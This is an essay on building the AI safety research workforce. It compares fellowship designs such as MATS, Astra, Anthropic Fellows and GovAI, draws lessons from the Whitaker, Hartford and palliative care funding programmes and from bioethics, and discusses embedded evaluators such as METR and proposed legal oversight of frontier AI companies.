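Suppose a physicist and a machine learning engineer apply, and each mark is out of ten. The physicist gets 9 for research skills, 4 for machine learning, 6 for software, 10 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. The engineer gets 6, 8, 8, 5 and 7. Without the relevance multiplier, the physicist wins by 7.6 to 6.6. But if the physicist's research is only distantly relevant and the engineer's is directly relevant, the multiplier lowers the physicist's score to 5.8 and the engineer wins. This may be the right result for a project that runs from June to August, but it is a poor one for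 a funder that hopes to attract people from other sciences. Such a funder should probably leave out the multiplier or reserve some places for them.

*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* compares applicants' scores with mentors' rankings to see whether high scorers do well. In random pairs of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, while chance would give 50%. But most low scorers never reached a mentor, so they had little chance of being ranked. Among applicants who did reach a mentor, the figure falls to 68%.

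Agreement with mentors is also a weak test, because mentors could be wrong. In a sample of 87 applicants, the score had almost no relation to performance on a separate work test that Anthropic designed. Those 87 had already done well in the earlier stages, which makes any relation harder to see.

A timed coding test did worse. In three earlier cohorts, it helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. The test may still have kept out people who couldn't program, since nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done. MATS has kept a three-to-five-hour coding assessment in the Empirical track for Winter 2027. The whole application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in those three cohorts of 37 to 58 fellows each.

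There is no sign yet that central review finds better fellows. Mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts, including one in which MATS had already centralised part of the process, and the summer 2026 cohort had no ratings when the analysis appeared. No single formula suits every mentor, either, because groups that study the inner workings of models favoured mathematics and research skills, while those that work on controlling AI systems gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. The better argument for central review is that it removed nearly 1,200 applications before mentors had to read them, though mentors still make the most important choice.

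### Selection through networks

Weaver relied on acquaintance because an officer who has watched someone work in a laboratory knows things that an application form does not contain. AI safety employers reason similarly when they look for a reference from a researcher they trust, and fellowships pass this preference on to their applicants. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, an invitation to apply to a programme in Berkeley, encourages applicants to name a referee from Constellation's network if they can. MATS asks for credible references and advises applicants to connect with the AI alignment community.

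Selecting fellows through a network disadvantages people whom the network doesn't reach or doesn't expect to succeed. Weaver wrote that the officers had no prejudice against women, but he assumed that a woman would marry and leave science. He therefore expected her career to last perhaps half as long as a man's and required her to present "a considerably stronger than average case". Barany calls the figure made up. Weaver considered race, religion and politics irrelevant in themselves, but told officers to take them into account if they might limit a candidate's effectiveness as a future leader, which gave the foundation a reason to discriminate because other people did.

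If women had to be better than men to win a fellowship, as Weaver's standard required, the women who won should have gone on to do better on average, at least after allowing for the obstacles they met later. A historian could attempt this comparison using Tournès and Lin's database, which can separate out the female fellows.

The same test applies to references in AI safety. If an insider's reference makes admission easier, fellows who got in without one should do better than those who had one. *MATS fellow selection* instead found that fellows with references from AI safety organisations got slightly higher ratings from mentors, though the rest of the application accounted for most of the difference. The sample was small, and mentors may give more generous ratings to people from organisations they know. The result is a weak basis for the site's recommendation to highlight these references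 to mentors. Doing so would help well-connected applicants even if it did not improve the cohort.

Tests can help outsiders, although they measure less than their designers hope. In summer 2026, fourteen applicants with low overall scores reached the mentors because they did well on the coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the fourteen lowest scorers who had advanced in the normal way. The sample is tiny, but a few hours of testing seems to have identified people whom CV grading had missed. MATS also waits until the second stage to contact referees, and then contacts them only for some candidates, which gives applicants without connections a chance to be noticed first. Central review has not visibly changed the results for men and women, and there are too few data on race to conclude much.

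High rejection rates make small advantages matter more. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and warns that good candidates may be rejected more or less by chance. Many fellowships nevertheless take fewer people than they have room for. The same overview suggests that generalists, such as people who could run programmes or operations, depend most on personal connections because they lack the research skills that fellowships select for. A funder could reduce the waste of good candidates by asking each programme to refer the applicants it narrowly rejects to other programmes.

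### Four current programmes

Other fellowships are designed differently from MATS. Anthropic pays fellows to work on its safety priorities under its own researchers. Constellation's Astra matches fellows with senior mentors, and its staff help fellows find jobs or start organisations. GovAI, a think tank founded at Yale in 2016, runs a policy fellowship in Washington and describes it in *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*. The MATS terms below come from its *Frequently asked questions*.

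| Programme | Length | Pay | Host | Who proposes the work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, from January 2027 | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months for some | $1,600 a week, plus housing | Independent non-profit, with outside mentors | Fellow, within a mentor's agenda | Train people for the whole field |
| Astra, from September 2026 | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Research centre | Host organisation, then fellow and mentor together | Move people into full-time safety work |
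| Anthropic Fellows, mid-2026 cohorts | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Frontier lab | Anthropic's mentors | Publish research on the company's priorities |
| GovAI, from January 2027 | 3 months | $21,000 in total | Think tank | Fellow | Start careers in American AI policy |

The table understates the Anthropic programme's role in recruiting staff. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time. Some places are also outside safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks for January 2027 in reinforcement learning and in the performance of machine learning systems. A count of new safety researchers should exclude fellows on those tracks unless their projects are on safety.

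GovAI is closest to the old academic model. Fellows spend two weeks exploring AI policy before choosing a topic, and can write anything from a journal article to an opinion piece. Selection begins with a written application and a 20-minute reasoning test, followed by a paid work test and an interview with reference checks. Paying for the work test is sensible because it lets applicants with little money afford to do it properly. But only people with the right to work in the United States can apply, whereas MATS sponsors visas and reports that about half its fellows come from abroad.

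### How long to train people

Employers disagree about how long they should observe candidates. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for MATS's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. Some wanted longer than the usual three months, which is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research.

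Both requests make sense if the aims are different. A short trial can show whether somebody codes well and fits with a team, but not what they do after an idea fails, because there is hardly time for one to fail. The promised increase in numbers also looks optimistic. Going from twelve weeks to four only triples the number of people who can take a turn, so the rest of the increase must come from giving each person less mentoring.

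MATS already has a version that combines the two. MATS (2025) announced that about 32 people in the stream led by the researcher Neel Nanda would spend five weeks in an online exploration phase in early 2026, and about eight of them would continue to the 12-week summer programme. If both phases are full-time, the first takes 160 person-weeks and the second 96, so most of the participants' time goes into selection. That may still be worthwhile if it prevents a year of supervising the wrong person. It is harder on applicants, who might have to leave a job for a one-in-four chance of continuing, though they don't have to move for the trial because it is online.

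A funder that wants to observe fellows for longer can extend the fellowship for only some of them. MATS offers a further 6 to 12 months to fellows who have a strong project and their mentor's endorsement, and it accepts about 80% of those who apply. Because MATS rejects so few applicants, the extension serves more to give fellows time than to select among them.

### Mentors and their projects

MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor and more frequent messages. Research managers, who need not be leading researchers, also meet most fellows weekly to help with planning and obstacles. Astra has the same arrangement. Using research managers lets scarce mentors support more people, though a manager can't replace a mentor's judgement about which experiments are worth doing. In a MATS review of its winter 2023–24 cohort, 38% of participants named mentorship as the most valuable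 part of the program.

Mentors can suggest projects or let fellows find their own. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, which gives newcomers a problem that is likely to produce a result within four months. Over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship. But a good paper on a mentor's idea doesn't show that the fellow could have thought of it, and employers find that ability hard to judge. GovAI's fellows practise it by choosing their own projects, though some may choose badly and produce little in three months.

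The choice of mentors also determines much of what fellows study. MATS staff seek out mentors, collect evaluations of them and propose how to divide fellows among research agendas. A MATS job notice, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), compares this work to grantmaking. A donor who wants to know what a fellowship will produce should therefore look at its list of mentors before its admissions criteria.

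### What to pay

Monthly pay in the four programmes runs from about $6,400 at MATS, which adds free housing, to about $16,700 at Anthropic. A low stipend lets a programme train more people for the same money and may put off applicants who care little about the subject. It also puts off people with children, debts or a well-paid job, and does not deter applicants whose parents can cover the rent. A high stipend opens the programme to people with such commitments, but it attracts some who mainly want the money or the employer's name, so the programme has to select fellows more carefully.

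MATS cut its stipend for the winter 2023–24 cohort but has since raised it, from $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026 to $19,200 for the same period in winter 2027. The increase makes sense if mentors are the scarcest resource. Saving about $4,000 per fellow achieves little when the number of mentors limits the size of the cohort, while a higher stipend may attract slightly better fellows, who make better use of the same mentors.

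### What a fellow leaves with

Fellows usually leave with a paper or report, some contacts and a reference. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the benefits that alumni named most often in MATS's 2025 survey were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The 123 alumni who chose to reply were probably more successful than the rest.

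References could be more useful. Some of the employers in Teichman's interviews complained that every professor calls their students brilliant, and wanted mentors to fill in a standard assessment covering qualities such as research judgement, speed, communication and independence. MATS mentors already rate fellows on four qualities, but *MATS fellow selection* found that an overall impression accounted for 60–70% of the variation in their ratings. A mentor who likes a fellow tends to rate them higher on everything. Employers would probably learn more from a few specific facts than from ratings, such as who chose the research question and how much the mentor had to rewrite.

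A Rockefeller fellow who returned to a post at home could use the training at once, but an AI safety fellow usually has to compete for a job after the stipend ends. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that technical fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people the whole field employed full-time in 2025.

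## Creating permanent research posts

Most of those graduates will need a job, and the less experienced will also need a supervisor. The number of people a field can absorb therefore depends on how many paid posts and senior people it has. Another fellowship programme increases neither, at least for several years. Funders in biomedical engineering, geriatrics and palliative care all tried to increase both, with very different results.

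### How supervision limits a field

Imagine a field with 100 senior researchers. Each supervises three juniors, and a junior takes four years to become senior. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The field then has 300 junior places, and a quarter of the juniors finish each year:

*Openings per year = seniors × juniors per senior ÷ years to become senior = 100 × 3 ÷ 4 = 75*

| Change | Junior places | Openings a year, once the field settles |
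|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 75 |
| Twice as many fellowships | 300 | 75 |
| 20 more senior posts | 360 | 90 |
| Four juniors per senior | 400 | 100 |
| Three years to become senior | 300 | 100 |

Doubling the number of fellowships only increases the number of unsuccessful applicants. The last two changes seem to offer a lot for little, but they may just mean that juniors get less attention or start supervising before they are ready. Extra senior posts help only if the field can find people to fill them.

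The juniors who finish need posts too. If ten seniors retire or leave each year and nobody pays for new posts, only ten of the 75 juniors who finish can stay, however good the other 65 are, and the field doesn't grow. If a funder pays for 30 more posts, the field gains 30 seniors that year and room for 90 more juniors.

At these ratios, a field would need about 1,333 seniors to take in 1,000 newcomers a year. AI safety had only about 1,100 full-time workers of all ranks in 2025. Even if every senior supervised six people, the field would need 667 seniors. Some fellowship graduates are experienced enough to work alone, and others will take safety jobs in organisations that nobody has counted. But there are too many graduates for small improvements in supervision to make up for the shortage of seniors.

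### Three attempts to enlarge a field

The Whitaker Foundation built up biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medicine. The Hartford Foundation did the same for geriatrics, and George Soros's Project on Death in America worked on palliative care, which relieves the suffering of seriously ill people. The Hartford figures below come from *Assessment of the Accomplishments and Impact* (2019), a report the foundation commissioned from the consultancy Isaacs/Jellinek. The figures for Soros's project come from its own final report, *Project on Death in America* (Open Society Institute, 2004).

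| | Whitaker | Hartford | Project on Death in America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1976–2006 | 1983–2015 | 1994–2003 |
| Spending on the field | Over $710 million | $474 million | $45 million |
| People supported | Nearly 1,500 faculty and over 400 graduate students | 1,164 fellows and junior faculty in its largest programme for doctors | 87 faculty scholars and 42 social workers |
| Later state of the field | Well over 100 university programmes | Under half of training places filled for 2026 | A recognised specialty, present in almost 90% of large hospitals |

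### Biomedical engineering

Whitaker Foundation chairman G. Burtt Holmes recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* that NIH and the National Science Foundation had been turning down grant applications from engineers who worked on medical problems. He thought only "massive spending" could fill the gap. According to *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell* (Bloom, 2005), the foundation decided in 1991 to spend all its money by 2006, and it raised its grants to $70 million a year.

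The Whitaker Foundation's largest awards paid for professors and buildings, and universities added their own money. Boston University received $14 million over five years and promised another $18 million, according to its *Summer calendar and community news edition* (2001). It planned to hire a dozen faculty, fund graduate fellowships and renovate laboratories. The University of Pennsylvania added $42.8 million to a $14 million award and planned seven new faculty posts, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. Johns Hopkins used $17 million for a new building and ten faculty, among other things, according to the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*.

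These three awards came to $45 million and helped create 29 posts, so Whitaker spent about $1.6 million per post. That figure includes money for buildings and students as well as the posts themselves, but leaves out the universities' share of the total cost. At 2027 rates, $1.6 million would cover the stipends of about 80 MATS fellows. But a professor can supervise students for decades, and a university that has put up a building for a department is unlikely to close the department when the grant runs out.

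The awards enabled 38 universities to set up departments, according to Purdue University's *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation* (2003). By the time Whitaker closed in 2006, the United States had nearly 75 departments, almost three times as many as ten years earlier. Congress also created a federal institute for the field in 2000. According to *BME 2.0*, this was probably a result of Whitaker's influence, and there are well over a hundred programmes today.

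Whitaker had help from rising federal spending on engineering and medical research and from a second foundation, named after Wallace Coulter, which paid for programmes, as *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development* points out. The same article discusses how hard it is to prepare students for jobs in industry, a problem that adding departments doesn't solve by itself. Still, the matching money is good evidence that universities wanted the field. Pennsylvania, for example, put in three dollars for every dollar from Whitaker.

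Whitaker's smaller research grants helped new professors through their first years. Peter Ma, who was developing materials for growing cartilage, told Bloom that he hadn't been ready to compete for NIH money when Whitaker funded him. Darrell Irvine, who received one of the last grants in 2003, thought NIH would almost certainly have rejected his project at that stage. Grateful recipients can't show what would have happened without the money, but both men describe a real problem. New professors need funding to produce the results that would win them a grant.

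### Geriatrics

Hartford started with teachers, reasoning that more academic geriatricians would train more practising ones. Its first programme gave 29 mid-career faculty a year of training at four leading medical schools, and 26 of them went on to spend much of their time teaching geriatrics. From 1988 it set up 28 Centers of Excellence at a cost of $71.5 million. These paid young doctors to do research and learn to teach without having to see patients all day. In the early years, 82% of the faculty they supported stayed in academic geriatrics, according to the John A. Hartford Foundation's *Centers of Excellence in Geriatric Medicine and Training*.

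Isaacs/Jellinek credits the centres with meeting about half the national need for academic geriatricians. In a survey, 90% of respondents had taught in the past year. Applying that rate to all 1,164 people supported gives about 1,050, against a forecast national need of 2,000 by 1990. This estimate is generous, because only 29% of those supported answered the survey and because it compares 27 years of trainees with the need in a single year. But American medical schools had at most about 200 academic geriatricians in 1983, so even half of 1,050 would have been a large increase.

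The teachers did not produce a lasting supply of practising geriatricians. The number with board certification rose from 6,789 in 1992 to 11,184 in 1996, then fell below 7,300 by the 2019 assessment. The American Geriatrics Society estimated that 20,000 were needed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Norman Volk, April 1, 2016* (2016), Volk, Hartford's former chairman, attributed the shortage to geriatricians training for an extra year and then earning less than many other specialists.

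Christopher Langston, who worked at the Hartford Foundation, said of its trainees, "People learned to do stuff that the real world wouldn't let them do." Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has mostly paid doctors by the visit, but a patient with five illnesses needs a long visit.

Young doctors still avoid geriatrics. The share of geriatric training places filled fell from 52% in 2021 to 44% in 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Geriatric residency slots go unfilled, report finds*. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP, 2026), which matches American doctors with training posts, reported that geriatrics was one of only eight subspecialties out of 81 to fill fewer than half their places for 2026. Across all 81, doctors filled 84% of places. Geriatrics has supervisors and empty places but too few people who want the job on the terms available, which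 is the reverse of the problem in the illustrative field.

Hartford spent 71% of its money on training and 5% on policy. With hindsight, it should probably have started on Medicare's payment rules much earlier, though it might still have failed. Even a foundation with half a billion dollars to give is tiny next to Medicare, and Hartford's board members did meet senators, without success.

The foundation did better when it changed what existing jobs required. It put $14.8 million into a long programme with surgical and other medical specialties. In 2000 the American Board of Surgery added geriatrics to its certification requirements, and about 24,000 surgeons had taken the exam by the time of the assessment. This required no new posts and no pay cuts for surgeons, though passing an exam doesn't prove that a surgeon treats older patients better. Muehlhauser describes how bioethics had gained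 a similar foothold when medical schools began to require ethics courses.

### Palliative care

The Project on Death in America mostly paid for the time of people who already had posts. Each faculty scholar got up to $76,500 a year for two years and spent 60% of their working time on palliative care. If all 87 scholars received the maximum, the scheme cost $13.3 million, less than Whitaker gave Boston University alone. The medical schools didn't have to create jobs for the scholars, who could start teaching at once.

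The scholars attracted $113.6 million in further funding for their work, more than eight times the maximum possible cost of the awards. They would have raised some of this money anyway, because the project chose people with good prospects. The positions they later held are a stronger sign of the project's effect. One scholar led the board that certified doctors in the field, another led a national centre that helped spread palliative care, and a third ran a project to add palliative care to hospital doctors' training.

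Palliative medicine later became a recognised specialty. NRMP's *SMS Program Results 2022 2026* (2026) lists it among the match's subspecialties, and it is not one of the eight that filled fewer than half their places. The project shares credit with several other funders, including Hartford and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which had much greater reach in public education.

Poor payment could have held back palliative care as it did geriatrics. Soros complained in 1994 that hospitals had no billing code for looking after a dying patient, so doctors had to find something to treat. The outcomes may have differed partly because of who benefits from the savings. Soros argued that aggressive treatment at the end of life costs much more than good palliative care. A hospital that expects to avoid some of those costs has a reason to employ a palliative team, even if insurers pay little for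 the team's visits. When a geriatrician in private practice keeps someone out of hospital, most of the saving probably goes to Medicare.

Donors have not been able to withdraw completely, because hospitals that will pay for trained specialists will not necessarily pay to train them. Cambia Health Foundation's *Sojourns Scholar Leadership Program Evaluation* reports that the foundation spent more than $25 million on emerging leaders in palliative care over the past decade. *Advancing Fellowship Training Through Philanthropic Support*, from AAHPM, the specialty's professional academy, lists a $1.2 million grant towards fellowship programmes.

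In all three programmes, the outcome depended heavily on who would pay the salaries later. Universities were willing to pay biomedical engineers, and hospitals were willing to pay palliative care teams. Medicare paid for geriatric care, but not well enough to attract doctors. The programmes differed too much in size and subject to rank fairly, and any of them might have gone differently under another payment system.

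### When a budget stops growing

Whitaker expected NIH to take over much of the support for biomedical engineers. NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, which *Biomechanics and neural control of movement, 20 years later* calls timely for the new engineering departments, but the growth then stopped.

When an agency's budget stops growing, there can be much less money for new applicants, because the agency still has to pay for earlier grants. Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year on four-year grants, paid in equal yearly instalments, so that a quarter of the budget, $25 million, is free for new grants each year. Its budget then doubles over five years, growing about 15% a year, and stays flat after that. In the last year of growth, the agency has $66 million for new grants. The next year it has $42 million, 36% less, even though its total budget hasn't been cut.

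The number of applicants doesn't fall when funding does. Laboratories take on more doctoral students during a boom, and several years later those students look for posts and grants of their own. NIH funded about three in ten research grant applications in 2003 but only about one in five by 2006. Young researchers had to compete with established groups that had more results to show. Biomedical engineers also lost their main alternative to NIH funding when Whitaker closed in 2006.

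Some of this is avoidable. If the imaginary agency set aside the full cost of each grant at the start, it would award $50 million in new grants in both the last year of growth and the year after. Fewer people would be funded at the peak, but the next group would have the same chance. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is now growing faster than NIH's did. A funder growing that quickly can protect its newest recruits by paying for posts in full when it announces them, or by holding back part of each year's increase for renewals.

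### Where AI safety fellows get stuck

In Teichman's late-2025 interviews for MATS, AI safety employers described many talented juniors but too few senior people to supervise them. Even well-funded organisations found that each senior could mentor only a few people before quality suffered. Employers therefore hired people who needed little supervision, which left juniors with fewer places to gain the experience that employers wanted.

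Some large organisations had people free to supervise new staff but couldn't get approval to hire them. Frontier labs also tended to choose their own engineers for jobs applying safety research to their products. These engineers already knew the company's systems, which a fellow from outside has little chance to learn.

The interviews collected impressions from organisations MATS chose and were not a survey, and fewer of them concerned governance. Employers who call senior people scarce may also mean scarce at the salary on offer, in which case money explains some of the shortage. But MATS runs a large programme for newcomers, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate a finding that the field can't absorb enough of them.

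Some fellows appear to move from one fellowship to the next, as might be expected if jobs are so scarce. A dataset compiled from public profiles covers 647 current and former fellows from nine late-stage programmes, including MATS, GovAI and ERA, a Cambridge-based fellowship. Of these fellows, 72 (11.1%) took another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20.2% at ERA but 6.9% at MATS, perhaps partly because MATS offers its own extensions.

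A second fellowship is not necessarily a sign of failure, since most last only a few months and two in a row can be a reasonable way to change careers. A low figure for repeat fellowships also does not prove that everyone else found work. The dataset includes people who were still in their first fellowship, and someone who gave up and returned to an ordinary software job would not count as repeating. A better measure of absorptive capacity would be the share of fellows in paid safety work two years later, with a separate count of those still on short grants.

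The dataset's compiler estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, went to frontier labs but not to safety teams. The estimate is rough because the compiler worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who worked in safety, without a formal definition. Job titles make this hard to judge, since an engineer outside the safety team may spend months making a model refuse dangerous requests. The figure also doesn't show whether the fellowship led these people to the labs or they would have gone anyway.

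### If AI does the junior work

Most employers Teichman interviewed wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an established research programme. But they also expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems took over more of it. Most of the technical organisations expected people who could open new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

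The interviewees made these forecasts before the much stronger models of 2026, so a funder should probably plan for the earlier end of the range. But the forecasts are only opinions, and MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report was.

The interviews give some reason to doubt, at least for now, that better tools would let juniors learn faster or let one senior supervise more of them. Senior engineers could spot and correct badly designed code from an AI agent. Juniors more often accepted it, and someone had to rewrite the result later. A junior with an AI agent can therefore produce more work for a supervisor to check. This evidence concerns software engineering, though, and a junior researcher who uses a model to find flaws in an experiment might need less help.

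The illustrative field shows what could happen if employers hired fewer juniors. If AI agents did so much of the routine work that each senior took on one junior instead of three, openings would fall from 75 to 25 a year, though the field might produce as much research as before. Ten seniors leave each year, so the field could still grow, but by at most 15 seniors a year instead of 65. If the 100 seniors took on fewer than 40 juniors between them, the field would eventually shrink. The effect would go unnoticed for about four years, because the juniors already in training would keep finishing.

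No single employer has much reason to prevent this. If an agent can do a junior researcher's work for less money, an employer who hires a junior anyway is paying to train someone who may leave for a competitor. This is a stronger argument for philanthropic funding than a general shortage of researchers, and it changes which posts funders should support. A post for running other people's experiments could be obsolete before its holder becomes senior. A junior post is more likely to stay useful if it gives the holder practice in choosing questions and catching mistakes, and if the grant also pays for a supervisor's time.

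Permanent posts can suit a fast-changing field because a professor can change topics without changing jobs, although a narrowly defined post could outlive its purpose. A supervisor on a short grant whose salary ends next year can't responsibly take on a student who needs four years of supervision. A sensible compromise is a five-year renewable post in a broad area, with an obligation to supervise.

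At $220,000 a year, the middle of the MATS Residency's range, such a post would cost $1.1 million in salary over five years. The $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026 would pay for 320 of them, before overheads and computing. Funders would struggle to find 320 people able to fill them, so a funder might follow the Project on Death in America and begin by buying part of the time of existing faculty, in this case computer science professors who already supervise students. Two years of funding may be too short, since the NIH grant winners in Myers's data drifted back towards their old topics within a few years. Before hiring anyone, the funder could ask the university to agree to take over a growing share of the salary from the third year. If no university agrees, the post will probably end with the grant.

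## Creating paid work in oversight

Universities took over salaries in biomedical engineering from philanthropic funders because they wanted the professors. Few organisations want an inspector, so paid work in oversight usually depends on a law, a court or an accrediting body. The nearest precedent for AI is bioethics, whose founders came mostly from outside medicine and gained lasting influence over how doctors behave.

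### How outsiders came to oversee doctors

For decades, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, which they mostly took to mean doing competent work in the patient's interest. Then heart transplants and other new treatments raised questions that medical skill could not settle. Trust in doctors also fell after scandals, especially the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Muehlhauser found that most of the medical profession saw such questions as a distraction from practising medicine. Theologians and philosophers took them up instead.

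The Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute at Georgetown turned this interest into full-time jobs. The Kennedy Institute also built a research library, edited an encyclopedia and produced television programmes. The Kennedy Foundation then funded a medical ethics programme at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and the first full programme at a medical school, in Wisconsin, in 1973. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, also contributed, so the $10 million to $20 million from philanthropists was only part of the field's budget.

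The institutes had people ready when the government needed them. Tom Beauchamp joined the Kennedy Institute in 1973 or 1974 and became the main author of the Belmont Report, which set out a federal commission's principles for research on human subjects. He also wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, so there was no market for a textbook and nobody had published one. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course, and instructors used Beauchamp and Childress's book, which had little competition. New doctors learned to discuss ethics using its four principles: respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and acting justly.

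Hospitals changed even faster. In 1983, a survey of more than 400 hospitals, each with over 200 beds, found that only 4.3% had ethics committees. Most of those committees dated from about 1977, the year after a court ruled on withdrawing life support from Karen Quinlan. A federal body, the President's Commission, then urged hospitals to set up committees and published a model bill. By 1985, about 60% of hospitals had one. In 1988, the organisation that accredits American hospitals began to require a committee or an equivalent, and nearly every hospital has one today.

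Accreditation can't explain most of this growth, because more than half of hospitals already had a committee three years before it was required. The court case and the commission's advice probably did more to start the committees, while accreditation spread them to reluctant hospitals and made them hard to abolish. Part of the growth may also come from comparing different groups of hospitals.

A committee doesn't necessarily create jobs, because a hospital can fill one with doctors, nurses and a chaplain who already work there. Required courses probably created more salaried posts, since somebody had to teach them every year. A funder that wants a rule to create careers should check whether the rule requires only a task, which existing staff can absorb, or also a qualified person to do it.

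### Why there was room for them

According to Robert Baker, bioethicists filled a gap left by the American Medical Association, which from 1903 to the 1970s let each doctor interpret its ethical principles. The association was also busy opposing Medicare and the racial integration of medicine. Baker compares the bioethicists to the cola companies that filled the gap when Prohibition took alcohol off the market.

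European medical societies, which had kept their authority, dealt with governments directly. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated how doctors would practise euthanasia and did not involve bioethicists in any major decision. Britain's National Health Service had too few dialysis machines, so it limited treatment to younger patients and avoided a public argument about it. An outside ethicist might have made the service defend that choice.

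The comparison with Europe does not prove that the vacancy was decisive, because American hospitals had to worry about lawsuits, whereas British doctors worked for a public service that could set policy centrally. American courts might have turned to outside experts even if the medical association had been more assertive.

### Objections to the new overseers

Many doctors objected that outsiders lacked the medical expertise to judge hard cases. They may also have disliked the outsiders' conclusions, because early bioethicists tended to be more cautious about new treatments and less willing to judge an act purely by its results. On expertise, bioethicists could fairly reply that knowing how likely a patient is to survive an operation doesn't settle whether the patient may refuse it. The complaint about caution is harder to dismiss, since delaying a useful treatment also harms people. Muehlhauser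 notes that people still debate whether the change was good overall.

Critics also complain that ethics committees have little power and depend on the hospitals they are supposed to judge. A hospital usually chooses the members and can ignore their advice. Albert Jonsen, a co-author of the Belmont Report, wrote that the committees "had no well defined task to perform".

Baker replies that committees relieved the distress that chaotic decision-making had caused. This is a real benefit, but staff can feel better about a decision without the patient being any safer. A stronger reply is that doctors may tell an adviser about a problem they would hide from an inspector. Bioethicists also shaped early laws and court decisions that still matter and that bind a hospital whatever its own committee thinks.

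An adviser is most useful when the people asking for advice want to get the decision right. If they would gain a lot by ignoring the advice, someone needs the authority to stop them. AI companies can lose a great deal of money by delaying a model, so relying on advisers alone would be riskier for AI than for most hospital decisions.

### What AI companies must do, and what they have promised

Oversight talent means people who can evaluate, audit, inspect or regulate AI systems and their developers, inside or outside government. Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Auditors check whether a company has followed its stated practices, and inspectors do similar work with legal authority.

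Some laws already create oversight work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents, but doesn't make them hire outside auditors. Companies can use their own staff for much of the work these laws require. In Britain, the government employs people to test frontier models at its AI Security Institute.

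American federal policy relies on companies' promises. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the framework binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Until it does, a company that breaks its promise to use outside auditors is more likely to be embarrassed than punished.

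Anthropic has gone further than the accord required. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). These are people from outside organisations who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They are supposed to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work alongside bank staff as a precedent.

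By October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had desks and equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and reports early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in frontier models, own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

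Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company thought pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which gives it some protection that a small evaluator would lack, but it may still prefer to keep Anthropic as a client.

The blogger SE Gyges thinks the comparison with banks is badly misleading. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close socially to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's position is closer to that of a hospital ethics committee, although METR has its own employees and publishes its findings.

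METR's first reports under the arrangement give both sides some support. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But they also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which was uncomfortable to publish about a host. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened, so readers at least know how much they must take on trust.

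### What a legal requirement would add

In November 2026 Amodei proposed turning arrangements like these into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation on frontier AI, which Stanton (2026) described in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. The parts that matter most for jobs are:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deployed one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
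- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity and for loss of human control.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
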